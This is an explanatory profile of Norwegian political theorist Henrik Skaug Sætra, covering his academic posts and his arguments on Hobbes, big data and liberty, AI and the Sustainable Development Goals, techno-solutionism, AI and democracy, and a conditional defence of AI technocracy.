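# Henrik Skaug Sætra: career, books and collaborations of a Norwegian political theorist of technology

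## Who is Henrik Skaug Sætra, and what posts has he held?

Henrik Skaug Sætra (born 1980) is a Norwegian political scientist who writes about the political, ethical and social effects of technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. He is an associate professor (*førsteamanuensis*) in the Department of Informatics at the University of Oslo, and previously worked at Østfold University College in south-eastern Norway. He has written books on big data and liberty, on technology and sustainable development, and most recently, in Norwegian, on AI and democracy.

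Sætra works in an informatics department, although his master's degree and doctorate are both in political science. His subject partly explains this. Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), a conference series, writes on its undated speaker page *Henrik Skaug Sætra* that he uses a background in political theory and philosophy to examine how technology interacts with individuals, groups and society. In *Technology and Sustainable Development* (2023), Sætra wrote that technology is "not just a tool to be used instrumentally for human purposes", because it also changes how people think, which solutions they notice and how they treat one another. If that is right, the design of an AI system is partly a political matter, and there is good reason for someone trained in political theory to work near the people who build such systems.

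In November 2023, the University of Oslo listed Sætra on his staff page under Regenerative Technologies, a research group within informatics. The university describes the group as highly interdisciplinary, combining informatics with futures studies, philosophy, ethics, design and critical theory. Its name comes from the distinction its members draw between ordinary sustainability, which means doing less harm to people and the planet, and regenerative sustainability, which means helping human and non-human living systems flourish. The group also uses "normative futures", or pictures of the future that people would want, to steer technological change. A political theorist fits easily into that work because it involves arguing about which futures are desirable.

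The group also works on physical materials. One project aims to set up a mobile library of the substances inside phones, laptops, servers and sensors, and another looks at the role of electric-vehicle batteries in Norway's energy transition. The university lists colleagues of Sætra's as the participants in both, but not Sætra himself. However, in 2024 he and Kari-Anne Kallerud Lyng, who takes part in both projects, gave a joint contribution on the life-cycle impacts of AI.

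### Degrees and the years at Østfold

Sætra defended his doctoral thesis, *Big Data's Threefold Threat to Liberty*, at the University of Oslo on 18 September 2020. The three threats were surveillance, nudging (steering people's choices by changing how options are presented) and the curation of information. Academic Press published his book with nearly the same title in 2021. In its list of defences, the university describes him as "Master in Political Science", without giving a year or an institution for that degree.

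Sætra's degree was a PhD. Several others on the same list hold the *dr. philos.*, the Norwegian doctorate for people who submit a thesis without first following a doctoral programme. The defence took place on Zoom, as did all nine that the university lists for political science in 2020.

His subject was unusual among the nine theses. The other eight candidates wrote on topics such as immigrant integration, river management, policy responses to disputes over Islam, and the arming of non-state groups. Only Martin Søyland came near computing, and he used it as a method for studying Norwegian parliamentary debates. Nine theses are a small sample, but they suggest that few others in the department where Sætra took his doctorate were studying digital technology as a political problem.

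By then he had been at Østfold for at least two years. In a 2018 paper, Sætra listed his affiliation as the college's Faculty of Business, Languages and Social Science. On the later speaker page, AMLD lists him in the Faculty of Computer Science, Engineering and Economics. He later moved to an informatics department, so he may have chosen to change faculties too, but a reorganisation would explain the change just as well. Colleges do redraw their faculties, and "business" in the older name overlaps with "economics" in the newer one.

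AMLD and the German academic publisher Waxmann both call him an associate professor at Østfold. Waxmann's author entry, *Skaug Sætra, Henrik*, also gives his year of birth. It includes the title "Ph.D.", so it must have been written after his defence in September 2020. Neither biography gives the date he became an associate professor or makes clear what position he held in 2018, before he had the doctorate that the rank normally requires.

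Sætra edited the 2023 Routledge volume towards the end of his time at Østfold, and the college paid to make it free to read. Nine of the 24 contributors, including Sætra, listed the college as their affiliation. They came from political philosophy, sociology, special education, computer science, business administration and innovation studies. So he was already working with colleagues from very different fields before he moved to Oslo.

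### The evaluation for Proba

Sætra has also published on a subject unrelated to technology. *Evaluering av handlingsplaner mot antisemittisme 2016–2023* (2023) evaluates Norway's action plans against antisemitism. Sætra was the first author, and his co-authors were Johannes Due Enstad, Ane Fürst Juul, Ida Gram, Jens Lunnan Hjort and Trude Thorbjørnsrud. The research firm Proba samfunnsanalyse published it as number 11 in its 2023 report series.

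Proba evaluated the state's overall efforts in the period on commission from the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, according to *Goals and focus areas*, a chapter of the Norwegian Government's later action plan against antisemitism. The later plan groups its measures under three headings: dialogue and a well-functioning democracy, knowledge and competence, and safety and security. The Government does not credit the evaluation with these headings, and its influence on them is unclear.

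Sætra's position at Proba is uncertain. The report came out the year he changed universities, so he could conceivably have been employed at the firm for a time. He could equally have worked on it as an outside expert or alongside an academic post. The University of Oslo lists the report among his publications but mentions no job at Proba. He is the report's first author, which suggests that he played a leading part in the evaluation but does not show that he was on the firm's staff.

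### Oslo, the research group and Pathwais

Sætra had moved to the University of Oslo by 2 November 2023, when the university put his staff page online. He may have started weeks earlier, since new employees sometimes wait that long for a page. The Routledge book, dated 2023, still lists him at Østfold. He therefore probably moved during 2023, though the affiliation in the book may have been out of date by the time it was published.

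In November 2023 the university listed him as associate professor under the heading "Regenerative teknologier". The Loop's page *Articles by Henrik Skaug Sætra* later listed him as Associate Professor of Sustainable Digitalisation at the Department of Informatics. That listing appeared by 23 July 2024, the date of an article on AI-supported democracy, or at some point afterwards. The Loop is the blog of the European Consortium for Political Research, a professional association for political scientists, so he kept a connection with his old discipline after changing department. The page gives his user name on the social network Bluesky as *spillteori*, Norwegian for "game theory".

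The fullest description of Sætra's recent posts is in the notes to *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Pondering AI. They list him as associate professor of sustainable digitalisation, head of the research group Technology and Sustainable Futures at the University of Oslo, and chief executive of a company called Pathwais.

The group he heads looks very much like Regenerative Technologies under a new name. His colleague Maja van der Velden took part in the older group's materials library and batteries projects. In *Kunstig intelligens og bærekraft* ("Artificial intelligence and sustainability"), a set of slides that cites newspaper articles from November 2025, she introduces herself as a member of "Teknologi og bærekraftig fremtid", the Norwegian form of the newer name. She also leads a Sustainable Futures Lab with a library of the minerals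 that digital devices, AI and green energy require. Regenerative Technologies had a Sustainability Lab and was seeking money for this kind of library. At least some of the people and projects have therefore carried over, but a merger with another group could also explain this.

Van der Velden says the group studies sustainable technological futures and takes a critical view of technology, looking at whole systems and at practice. Her own slides cover AI's use of energy, water, land and minerals. This work is quite different from the political theory Sætra trained in, and as head he is responsible for a wider field than the one he writes about.

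Pondering AI describes the company Pathwais in a single phrase, as "connecting strategy, uncertainty, and action through scenario-based risk management". Because nobody can forecast the future with confidence, an organisation using this approach generally draws up several plausible futures, works out how its present plans would fare in each, and then decides what to do now and which warning signs to watch for. A manufacturer might ask, for example, what would happen to its strategy if a key mineral doubled in price or regulators banned it.

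The description leaves open whether Pathwais sells software, advice or both, who its customers are, and when it began. The method is clearly related to the futures studies that his research group practises, but the two differ in purpose. The group's normative futures are ones that people would want to bring about, while a risk manager's scenarios include many that nobody wants.

There is less evidence for 2026. The Loop's author page lists his Oslo title and has a 2026 copyright line, but a website can update that line automatically without changing the biography. Cappelen Damm Agency's undated page *Henrik Skaug Sætra*, which accompanies his Norwegian book on democracy, also lists him as an associate professor at Oslo. Neither source indicates a promotion or a new employer. September 2025 is therefore the last firm date for his rank, his leadership of the group and his position at Pathwais.

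### Editorial work and public appearances

Sætra's one well-documented editorship is of a book, the 2023 Routledge volume. No journal editorship or editorial board seat appears in the biographies from his university, his publishers and the conferences where he has spoken. His journal publications listed by the University of Oslo include a 2023 article on generative AI in *Technology in Society* and two book reviews in *Prometheus*, from 2021 and 2023.

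It is less clear what role Sætra had in two interdisciplinary collections from Waxmann, *Discussing Borders, Escaping Traps* (2019) and *Living Alliances, Leaving Alliances* (2022). Waxmann lists both under his name, but the heading could apply to an editor or to someone who wrote a single chapter. The University of Oslo's short list of his books omits both but includes the volume he edited for Routledge, so he more likely contributed chapters than edited either collection. This is not strong evidence, because the list is selective and also omits *Play the game* (2019), which Cappelen Damm Agency names as an earlier book of his.

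Sætra is also a frequent guest and speaker. In 2023 he appeared on the podcast Pondering AI, in an episode on AI for sustainable development and in its discussion series. In 2024 he took part in an edition of *Debatten*, a debate programme of the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK, on whether AI means the end. He has written opinion pieces for the newspapers *Aftenposten*, *Klassekampen* and *Morgenbladet*, and in 2022 the local paper *Halden Arbeiderblad* ran an article about his wish to make AI easy to understand. The OECD listed him as a speaker at the 2024 summit in Serbia of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Its page *Henrik Skaug Sætra* introduced him as a researcher in the philosophy and ethics of technology, and the listing gave the University of Oslo as his affiliation and no office in the partnership.

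## How did he get from Hobbes to big data and AI?

Sætra wrote about Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, before he wrote about data. He published an article on Hobbes and the natural world in 2014 and one on big data and science in 2018. He kept writing about Hobbes after his doctorate, with two more articles in 2021 and 2022, one of which is about machines.

Hobbes asked what life would be like without a government, a condition he called the state of nature. In it, people compete for the same goods, distrust one another and seek glory. Nobody is safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining with others. Everyone has a right to everything, but the right is worthless because nobody has a duty to respect it. People disagree about what is good, but they all fear violent death, so they have reason to authorise a sovereign, a common power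 strong enough to keep the peace. The sovereign must protect their lives and leave them as much liberty as peace allows.

### A Hobbesian case for world government

Hobbes applied this reasoning to single states. Sætra (2022) extended it to the whole world in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, a single-author article published in the journal *Philosophies* that June. He calls the argument Hobbesian but "no longer Hobbes' own", because Hobbes wrote little about relations between states and never proposed a contract among them.

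Sætra begins with human nature. He keeps Hobbes's gloomy psychology because it explains why people without a government come into conflict. Some theorists of international relations drop that psychology but keep the structure of Hobbes's argument.

Next he argues that people in Hobbes's state of nature can form groups and cooperate rather than each fighting alone, but they cannot count on the cooperation lasting. Hobbes's own examples include Native Americans living in families, and in *De Cive* he called a family "a little city". He also thought that some contracts would hold there, such as a promise to pay a ransom. On this reading, the famous line that life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short" is partly rhetoric. The existence of states, alliances and treaties therefore does not prove that humanity has left the state of nature.

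Sætra reads Hobbes as arguing that a political body has value only if it serves individuals, and that peace matters because it spares them from violent death. A state is worth keeping as long as it does this better than the alternatives. Sætra disagrees here with Immanuel Kant, who wanted a peaceful federation of peoples whose states would remain sovereign.

Finally, he judges the present order by that standard. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and other states sent money and equipment but no troops. In the following months, the UN's climate panel reported that governments were doing far too little to limit warming, although they had the technical and economic means. Sætra concludes that the system of sovereign states may be a late stage of the state of nature, and that anyone who accepts Hobbes's reasoning should look for a workable path to a world government.

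The political theorist Charles Beitz objected to comparing states with individuals, because states are much less equal in power and strong states are not vulnerable in the same way. In *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, Sætra replies that nuclear weapons can destroy an entire state, that foreign powers can undermine one through social media, and that assassins can kill the individual leaders who make its decisions. These replies only partly answer Beitz, because few states have nuclear weapons and a state usually outlives its leader. A superpower therefore has less reason to submit to a common power than a person whom any neighbour could kill.

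Hobbes himself supplied another objection. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but added that they still protect their subjects' industry, so their standoff does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government. Sætra answers that the individual state of nature was less wretched than Hobbes's famous line suggests, and so more like the condition of kings. But a milder state of nature gives people less reason to hand so much power to a sovereign to escape it.

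Sætra can avoid the comparison by treating states as accidents of history and asking only which arrangement keeps individuals safest. But then he has to show that a world state would do better, and the war and the climate crisis are evidence only that the present order does badly. He concedes that a world state might be too large to be stable, that a war of conquest to create one could do terrible harm, and that a gradual transfer of power to the United Nations looks unlikely. He also accepts that a government founded on Hobbes's theory need not be liberal or democratic.

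### The environment, human needs and machines

Sætra's 2014 article, *The state of no nature*, applied Hobbes to environmental politics. Hobbes valued nature only for its use to humans, but he wanted commonwealths to last as long as mankind. A government that neglects the environment for short-term gain undermines its own stability, so on Sætra's reading self-interest is enough to justify protecting nature. In a 2020 article he combined Hobbes with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs to work towards a Hobbesian liberal democracy, so he evidently does not think that Hobbes leads only to authoritarian rule.

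Sætra connected Hobbes to AI most clearly in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action* (2021), an article on responsibility. He took Hobbes's theory of representation, in which a representative acts on someone else's authority and the person who gave the authority owns the action, and applied it to two problems in the ethics of technology. A "responsibility gap" opens when a machine causes harm and nobody seems fairly responsible, because even its makers could not predict what it would do. A "retribution gap" opens when people want to punish someone for the harm but find no suitable target.

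Sætra thinks a "veil of complexity" makes machine actions look more mysterious than they are. Excusing designers when their machines are unpredictable would create a moral hazard, because a company could escape blame by building machines it did not understand. This is a good reason for the law to refuse the excuse, but a weaker reason to think a designer deserves blame, since a rule can have good effects and still hold someone responsible for harm they could not have foreseen.

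### Why science still needs people

By then Sætra had written about what computers could take over from humans. In *Science as a Vocation in the Era of Big Data* (2018), he examined two claims by enthusiasts. One was that scientists with enough data need no theory. Chris Anderson had written in *Wired* in 2008 that "the numbers speak for themselves". The other was that big data gives trustworthy results because it is free of human judgement, and so of human error.

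Sætra disputes the first claim by comparing big data with behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied what people do and ignored what they think. Both can predict a lot while explaining little. For example, analysts may find that people unhappy with their municipality's care services tend to want to move away, but the correlation does not reveal the process behind it. Predictions from past data also assume that the future will resemble the past, which favours the status quo.

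Big data analysis still depends on human judgement. People build and adjust the systems, decide where to use them, interpret the results, and choose and code much of the data. Deleting gender from a data set does not make the analysis neutral, because many other variables can still identify women. Sætra grants that big data reduces the influence of some personal quirks and of the human urge to judge, but he objects that talk of neutrality hides the choices that remain.

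Sætra gave two reasons why science still needed people. The first was creativity. A computer can generate a vast number of new combinations of ideas, but someone has to recognise the promising ones, and he thought this took a scientist's trained intuition and passion for the subject. He limited the claim to what computers could do "at present". AI has advanced a great deal since 2018, and this reason is now much weaker.

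The second reason, that science is a social and moral undertaking as well as a technical one, has lasted better because it still applies as computers become more capable. A society has to decide which questions matter and which methods are acceptable, and Sætra doubts that people would regard science as legitimate if no humans took part.

In the same article Sætra left aside the effect of big data on liberty and referred readers to the legal scholars Julie Cohen and Karen Yeung. He was publishing on the subject a year later.

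### How much Hobbes is in the dissertation?

Hobbes probably had very little influence on Sætra's dissertation. In 2019 Sætra published an article on each of the dissertation's three threats to liberty, and these probably formed its core. In his summaries of the articles on surveillance and curation, he names George Orwell and Alexis de Tocqueville, not Hobbes. The publisher's page for his subsequent book, *Big Data's Threat to Liberty* (2021), lists no chapter on Hobbes and mentions him only among Sætra's other interests.

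The link is more one of method, since in both bodies of work Sætra judges an arrangement by what it does to individuals. But Hobbes feared a lack of power at the centre, while Sætra's work on big data is about people and companies with too much power over others.

In the book, Sætra argues that people misunderstand this danger because they use the word "liberty" without defining it, or define it badly. Much of his argument relies on two conceptions of liberty that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. Positive liberty is self-mastery, or a person's ability to direct their own life.

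### Surveillance

Phones, cars, household devices, websites and cameras with facial recognition collect data about the people around them. In *Freedom under the gaze of Big Brother* (2019), Sætra argues that this data collection threatens both positive and negative liberty. He thinks the argument from positive liberty is stronger, but the argument from negative liberty is sufficient.

Nobody has to threaten or punish the people under surveillance for them to lose liberty. Sætra's reasons are that others can abuse the information, that people have a right not to be observed even when the observer means well, and that observation itself affects those who are observed. He put the last point simply to Science Norway, in *Big Brother is watching you*: "If someone is watching us, we lose some of our freedom." (The article also introduces him as a researcher for Proba, so he did have a position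 at the firm.)

One objection is that people with nothing to hide lose nothing by being watched, particularly if they never notice it. Sætra's point about changed behaviour does not apply to people who are unaware of being watched. In their case his argument relies on a right not to be observed, which someone who sees no harm in unnoticed observation is unlikely to accept.

Another objection is that people agree to share their data. Sætra replies that modern life offers so few alternatives that taking part is "akin to" being forced. His argument is convincing for a phone or a bank account, which are hard to live without, but less so for a social network that a user could leave.

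### Nudging

A nudge, such as a default setting, leaves every option open. With big data, a company or political party can tailor nudges to a particular person's weaknesses. Sætra developed his case against this after the thesis and the book, with Stuart Mills of the London School of Economics. Their 2022 paper, *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, describes a party that, just before an election, shows each voter people the voter admires and hints that those people have voted a certain way, without asking the voter to do anything.

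Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’: Big Data as a Mode of Regulation by Design*, considered such techniques subtle but extraordinarily powerful, and held that liberal theory offers little basis for objecting to them once a company has disclosed them and the user has consented. Sætra and Mills disagree, basing their argument on negative liberty. They briefly discuss Hobbes, for whom the will is the decision that ends deliberation, and freedom is acting on it without hindrance from others. Sætra and Mills add that the will itself must have formed without interference for which other people are morally responsible.

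Sætra and Mills distinguish four ways of influencing people. Threats openly make people act against their will, and lies do so covertly. Rational persuasion openly changes what people want by giving them arguments. "Subversion of the will" changes what they want by means that they don't notice and that bypass reasoning. Sætra and Mills put much of what is called nudging in this last group. The voter in their example faces no threat and keeps every option, but carries out the party's will while believing it is their own.

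Sætra and Mills argue that liberals should count this as interference. They ask the reader to imagine a strong person blocking an office door. A weaker colleague could in theory push past, but nobody would call that colleague free to leave. Sætra and Mills think it is arbitrary to count the physical obstacle but ignore psychological pressure that a person is equally unable to resist.

The best evidence against Sætra and Mills comes from experiments on disclosure. In one hospital study, researchers told patients about a nudge and the patients still went along with it, which does not look like manipulation. Sætra and Mills answer that the patients may have just trusted the doctor, and that telling people about a nudge does not tell them which bias it targets, who chose it or why. This answers cases where disclosure leaves out those details, but not cases where a nudge's designers explain everything.

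Sætra and Mills have more trouble separating nudges from ordinary influence. Flattery and advertising also work partly by bypassing people's reasoning, and flatterers and advertisers do this on purpose. Sætra and Mills accept much of this. They call nudging "largely untenable" if people must understand and identify with the reasons they act on, and would replace it with rational persuasion. That requirement sounds close to positive liberty, which they set out to avoid. They defend it by saying that they object only to the hidden process and do not tell anyone what to want.

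### The curation of information

Algorithms select much of what people read and watch online. People already prefer information that supports their beliefs, and a system designed to please them supplies more of it. This creates "filter bubbles", in which a person rarely sees opposing views, and "echo chambers", in which people of similar opinions gather. In *The tyranny of perceived opinion*, Sætra (2019) argues that these undermine individuality and autonomy, which are closer to positive than to negative liberty.

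Tocqueville feared that a democratic majority could press people into conformity, and Sætra fears that algorithms could exert a similar pressure without anyone forbidding an opinion. An algorithm's suggestions, and the way it portrays people, create expectations that those people tend to follow. Sætra was the guest on the Philosophical Disquisitions podcast episode *The Internet and the Tyranny of Perceived Opinion*, which discussed the possibility that society becomes more polarised and more conformist at the same time. This can happen if groups grow further apart while the members of each group become more alike.

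A defender of these systems could argue that they give people what they want and that people are free to read narrowly. Sætra admits that the preference for agreeable information is partly human nature, but replies that the systems also lead people through the expectations they create. Whether this answers the objection depends on how much algorithms narrow people's views beyond what their own habits would, and finding that out requires measurements as well as philosophical argument.

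The book has a chapter on the three threats "in concert". Surveillance supplies the data for the personality profiles, and the profiles make it possible to tailor nudges. Sætra and Mills therefore want governments to protect privacy by regulation, which would weaken the other forms of power by limiting the data they depend on. A state strong enough to do that could also watch its citizens, which brings Sætra back to questions Hobbes wrote about. *The ethics of trading privacy for security* (Sætra, 2022) discusses the old trade-off between liberty and security and lists the social contract among its keywords.

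## What do his books on sustainability and democracy argue?

After *Big Data's Threat to Liberty*, Sætra turned from individual freedom to what societies try to do with technology, starting with a short book on AI and sustainable development.

### AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

In 2015 the United Nations adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), a set of social, economic and environmental goals for 2030 with 169 more specific targets. *AI for the Sustainable Development Goals* (Sætra, 2022) takes the economic, social and environmental goals in turn and then assesses AI's overall effect. Sætra had already set out a method in *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Sætra, 2021), which went through all 17 goals.

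The article was partly a reply to Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues, who in 2020 counted how many targets AI could help or hinder. Their results were mostly favourable. Under the goal of ending poverty, for example, they thought AI could help with every target and hinder 43% of them. Sætra objects that a count gives a trivial benefit the same weight as a serious harm. It can also credit AI with the same benefit several times. For example, if AI speeds up economic growth, it reduces poverty only through that growth, and only if poor people get a share of it. Evidence that a tool works is also often evidence that someone can misuse it. A model that detects money laundering, for example, can also help launderers avoid detection.

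Sætra therefore separates AI's direct effects on a goal from its indirect effects through another goal. He also asks whether progress on the goal would have "ripple effects" elsewhere. He looks for benefits and harms at three levels: micro (among people and groups within a country), meso (in a country or region as a whole), and macro (between countries).

Goal 4, for example, calls for inclusive and equitable education of good quality. Vinuesa and colleagues found evidence that AI could help with 93% of its targets and hinder 60%. Sætra agrees that the benefits could be large. Software that analyses how pupils learn could improve teaching, and an AI tutor could reach children in remote places at low cost. Better schooling in poorer countries would also have large indirect effects, helping with gender equality, work, innovation and the quality of institutions.

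The harms depend on who builds the tutor and for whom. A company that focuses on its profitable home market may improve the quality of education there while children in other countries fall further behind. Profits and expertise would also gather in the few countries that control the data and computing power.

In the book, Sætra turns this into paired lists of questions, as he explained in *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, a 2023 episode of Pondering AI. A developer first checks how a product supports education, then must answer critical questions about who can get it and whether it works equally well for all groups. Without the second list, a company can look only at the pupils who use its product, label the product "AI for good" and put the coloured SDG boxes on its website.

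This method is good at finding harms that a test of a single product would miss, but it does not measure them. Sætra describes his article as adding another voice to the expert opinions of Vinuesa and colleagues, and he sorts the goals into five groups by his own judgement. Someone who expected cheap tutors to spread quickly could use the same levels and reach a more hopeful conclusion. His concern about who controls the technology has lasted better than his 2021 worry that companies would have to develop tutors for a wide range of languages, which is less pressing now that general-purpose chatbots work in many of them.

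Sætra does not expect companies to ask the critical questions unprompted. He spent a couple of years as a sustainability consultant at KPMG, and he told Pondering AI that reading Hobbes and Machiavelli had left him sceptical about human nature. When he examined Google's and Microsoft's sustainability reports, he learned little about AI's effects from the figures and found the accounts of the companies' good works unsystematic. He proposes reporting in tiers, with a few basic indicators for every company and more detailed ones for particular sectors and activities. Investors could then punish companies that do harm, while regulation would prevent the worst harms.

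He also admits that the goals have gaps. They deal poorly with privacy and autonomy, because a loss that falls on everyone equally does not show up as an inequality. They also contain relatively little about democracy, because governments with very different political systems had to agree on the text. The SDGs are therefore not enough for understanding how AI affects democracy, and Sætra later wrote a separate book on that subject.

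### When is technology the right remedy?

Sætra edited *Technology and Sustainable Development: The Promise and Pitfalls of Techno-Solutionism* (2023) and wrote its introduction, chapter on key concepts and conclusion. Techno-solutionism is the habit of treating social and political problems as if technology alone could solve them. The book's central question is when a technological remedy is reasonable and when it is an example of this habit.

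Sætra told Pondering AI in September 2025 that his work on sustainable development always concludes that technology has real potential but that realising it takes political choices. A remedy becomes techno-solutionist when its supporters hope to "optimize away" the social and political disagreements that seem to hold the technology back. He returned to techno-solutionist fixes in a later paper with the philosopher Evan Selinger.

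Sætra thinks that if AI made even a small cut in emissions from large sectors such as concrete and construction, a sizeable rise in AI's own emissions could be acceptable, as long as somebody counted them. AI would then be dealing directly with part of the climate problem. He is more doubtful about geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate) because it lets people avoid radical changes to their economic and political systems. He also notes that companies use AI to extract oil and gas as well as to plan wind farms.

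Sætra wants societies to decide what they value before they look for technology that would help. This is sensible advice for a government about to buy a system because it is new. But it is hard to follow completely if, as he claims in the 2023 book, technology changes how people think and which solutions they notice. In that case, people cannot settle all their values before the technology arrives and would have to keep revising both their values and their technology. Waiting for agreement can also do harm when the problem is urgent, and a partial fix may allow more time for the political changes he wants.

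Marinelli's review of the book in the journal *Prometheus* begins with the old saying that to someone with a hammer, every problem is a nail. On this view, the mistake happens early, when people frame a problem as technical and stop considering other remedies. Marinelli traces this faith in technology to familiar stories of progress.

### From weaker skills to weaker institutions

In *How to Save Democracy from Artificial Intelligence*, Sætra (2025) examines what democracy is and how AI may turn it into something else. Cappelen Damm published the 186-page book in Norwegian as *Hvordan redde demokratiet fra kunstig intelligens*. No English edition had appeared when Sætra discussed it on the Pondering AI podcast in September 2025.

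Sætra begins with individual citizens, who need to follow an argument longer than a list of bullet points, pick out what matters in it, and make their own case in a way that another person might respond to. He calls these abilities "key democratic competencies" and expects people to lose them through lack of practice, since many now use generative AI to read, summarise and write for them. This is plausible, but the size of the loss depends on how people use the tools. Having a chatbot write every letter to the council gives someone less practice at persuading others, but asking it to explain a difficult budget may help them understand more politics than before.

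AI also affects how people treat one another. A chatbot that praises its users, always listens and needs nothing in return may make them less patient with other people, who demand more. Sætra adds the older worry about echo chambers, and told Pondering AI that the worldviews of different groups are much further apart than they used to be. He had been more cautious a year earlier, when he wrote in *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, an essay published by The Loop in July 2024, that the evidence did not support fears that echo chambers and filter bubbles increase polarisation. His argument about lost skills does not depend on polarisation, so the earlier statement would not undermine it, even if correct.

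Governments are also tempted to replace staff with chatbots, which can be faster and cheaper. Sætra accepts that this is often an improvement, but he worries that people will come to see themselves as customers. Customers judge a service and demand what they are owed, while citizens also have duties and help decide what the state should provide to other people. If a machine answers every enquiry, government becomes more distant and it is harder to know whom to hold responsible. Someone renewing a passport loses little by dealing with a machine, but a parent disputing a school closure needs to reach somebody with the authority to reconsider it.

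Sætra defends slow and messy political processes. People who argue over a local decision learn what their neighbours want and why, and work out together what the problem is. He thinks municipal politics, though frustrating, is particularly valuable as a "school of democracy" because people can apply what they learn there to politics at higher levels. An AI system could reach a similar decision more quickly, but people wouldn't learn anything from the process. The system would also need a goal, such as economic growth or lower emissions, and a society's goals keep changing as people argue about them.

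### "Democratic AI" and the Habermas machine

Sætra's main examples come from Google DeepMind. The first is a 2022 paper, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. People played an online investment game for money, starting with unequal sums. Each player chose how much to put into a shared fund, which then paid money back to the group. The researchers trained an AI system to find a rule for dividing the proceeds that most players would vote for. The rule it found reduced the initial inequality, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority against human-designed rules.

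Sætra thinks the system is useful for many things but democratic mostly in name. Majority rule is often part of democracy, but he considers deliberation central, and a system that searches for the most popular rule leaves deliberation out. The experiment's design supports him, since the players voted on finished rules and did not have to work one out together. However, the researchers were using the vote to test whether an AI system could serve human preferences, not proposing a form of government. Sætra's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the name, and to any plan to govern this way, than to the experiment.

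The second example is harder for him to dismiss, because its designers had deliberation in mind. They named the "Habermas machine" after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher associated with deliberative democracy. It takes the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement that everyone might accept. Sætra told Pondering AI that the machine did better than human mediators at producing statements people supported. He objects that the participants never have to deal with one another. They may be happy with the result without knowing what the others wanted, so they are no better prepared for their next disagreement.

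He fears that the next step could be a "digital twin", a software model of a citizen that takes part in politics on the citizen's behalf. Supporters call this direct democracy on a large scale, and he grants that people could enter their own preferences and switch the twin off whenever they wanted to vote in person. But somebody would have to translate political questions into quantities a computer can handle and decide how to combine the answers. Those choices are political, and they would give the designers many chances to influence the outcome.

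### Remedies and reviews

Sætra wants schools and universities to teach technology together with the humanities and social sciences, so that the people who build AI systems understand how those systems affect society. He supports the European Union's AI Act, its Digital Services Act, which includes rules on content moderation and political advertising, and its Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. He regrets that European politicians have begun to retreat from such rules for the sake of growth. To protect journalism, he favours making big technology companies share revenue with local independent media and cites Canada as a model.

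Sætra is also concerned about Europe's dependence on American technology companies. He thinks Europe can build its own alternatives or regulate foreign systems strictly enough to make them safe. Public buyers also have some power. Norwegians have debated whether to buy Chinese electric buses that the manufacturer might be able to switch off remotely, and Sætra thinks a municipality could insist on buses that work without an outside connection.

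These measures deal with companies and citizens' skills more than governments' own use of AI. A council could obey every EU law he praises and still replace most of its front-line staff with chatbots. He leaves that decision to voters and politicians, which fits his belief in politics but makes the remedy depend on the skills he thinks people are losing.

The Norwegian reviews were favourable, with one reservation. Varg Lukas Folkman, writing in the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*, called Sætra's 2025 book "important, interesting and uneven". Tom Hetland of *Stavanger Aftenblad* found it important, well written and thought-provoking, and the editors of *HR magasinet* called it frighteningly up to date. Cappelen Damm chose these lines for its own page, so it is more surprising to find the word "uneven" there than the praise.

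Sætra's 2019 book, *Play the game*, is probably about game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The title suggests this, and his Routledge biography lists game theory among the subjects he has worked on.

### The earlier defence of technocracy

Five years before the book on democracy, Sætra made an argument that seems opposed to the book's. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) extends technocracy, which usually means government by experts, to AI systems. In his version, people still decide what kind of society they want, and AI chooses and carries out the policies to achieve it.

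He builds the defence from three premises: a society should judge policies by its fundamental values, it should adopt the policies that do best by that standard, and AI is better than humans at finding and enacting those policies in certain areas. The third premise was an assumption about the future, as Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do this and wrote that readers could consider the paper "null and void" until it could.

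To set aside technical doubts, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits, and it returns policies that reliably beat those of human experts, though nobody can work out how it arrives at them. Because the decisions are good, any reason for a society to refuse the box must be political.

Sætra considers five such reasons. Some people, following Aristotle, think humans need political activity to live well. Sætra replies that few people take much part in politics now, and that a debate about basic values might be easier to join than one about policy details. Others hold that a government is legitimate only if citizens participate in it. He answers that citizens could choose the values and even help design the algorithms. His example is WeBuildAI, a project in which participants shaped a system for transporting donated food. The system made the service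 more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer.

A third objection is that machines without morality should not make decisions that affect human welfare. Sætra says that, taken literally, this would rule out even brake assistance in cars. The fourth is that nobody could understand the AI's reasoning. He compares the AI to an economist whose methods politicians cannot follow but whose tax system they can judge by its results. The last objection is that nobody would be accountable for mistakes, and he suggests holding a human council or the system's producers responsible.

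The comparison with the economist is the weakest of these replies, because other economists can check a colleague's work and a minister can ask for reasons. John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, had argued that existing opacity does not justify accepting a more serious kind. Sætra answered that he was describing a system that might improve on the present, not an ideal one.

He concludes that the five objections fail if people set society's direction democratically, the system is supervised, responsibility is clear, and humans can take over when the system fails. He adds that a real system, unlike the box, would have makers who hold values and usually want to make a profit.

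### Are the two positions consistent?

Sætra's 2020 article and his 2025 argument about what people learn from politics are consistent in one important respect. He never recommended handing power to existing AI, and he tested the idea for a democratic reason. In the 2020 article he chose not to assume that democracy is good, so that its defenders would have to show why. According to the University of Oslo's summary of a later seminar, he concluded that if human involvement in politics really matters, democracy may need "new, and stronger, defences". His 2025 argument looks like an attempt to supply one.

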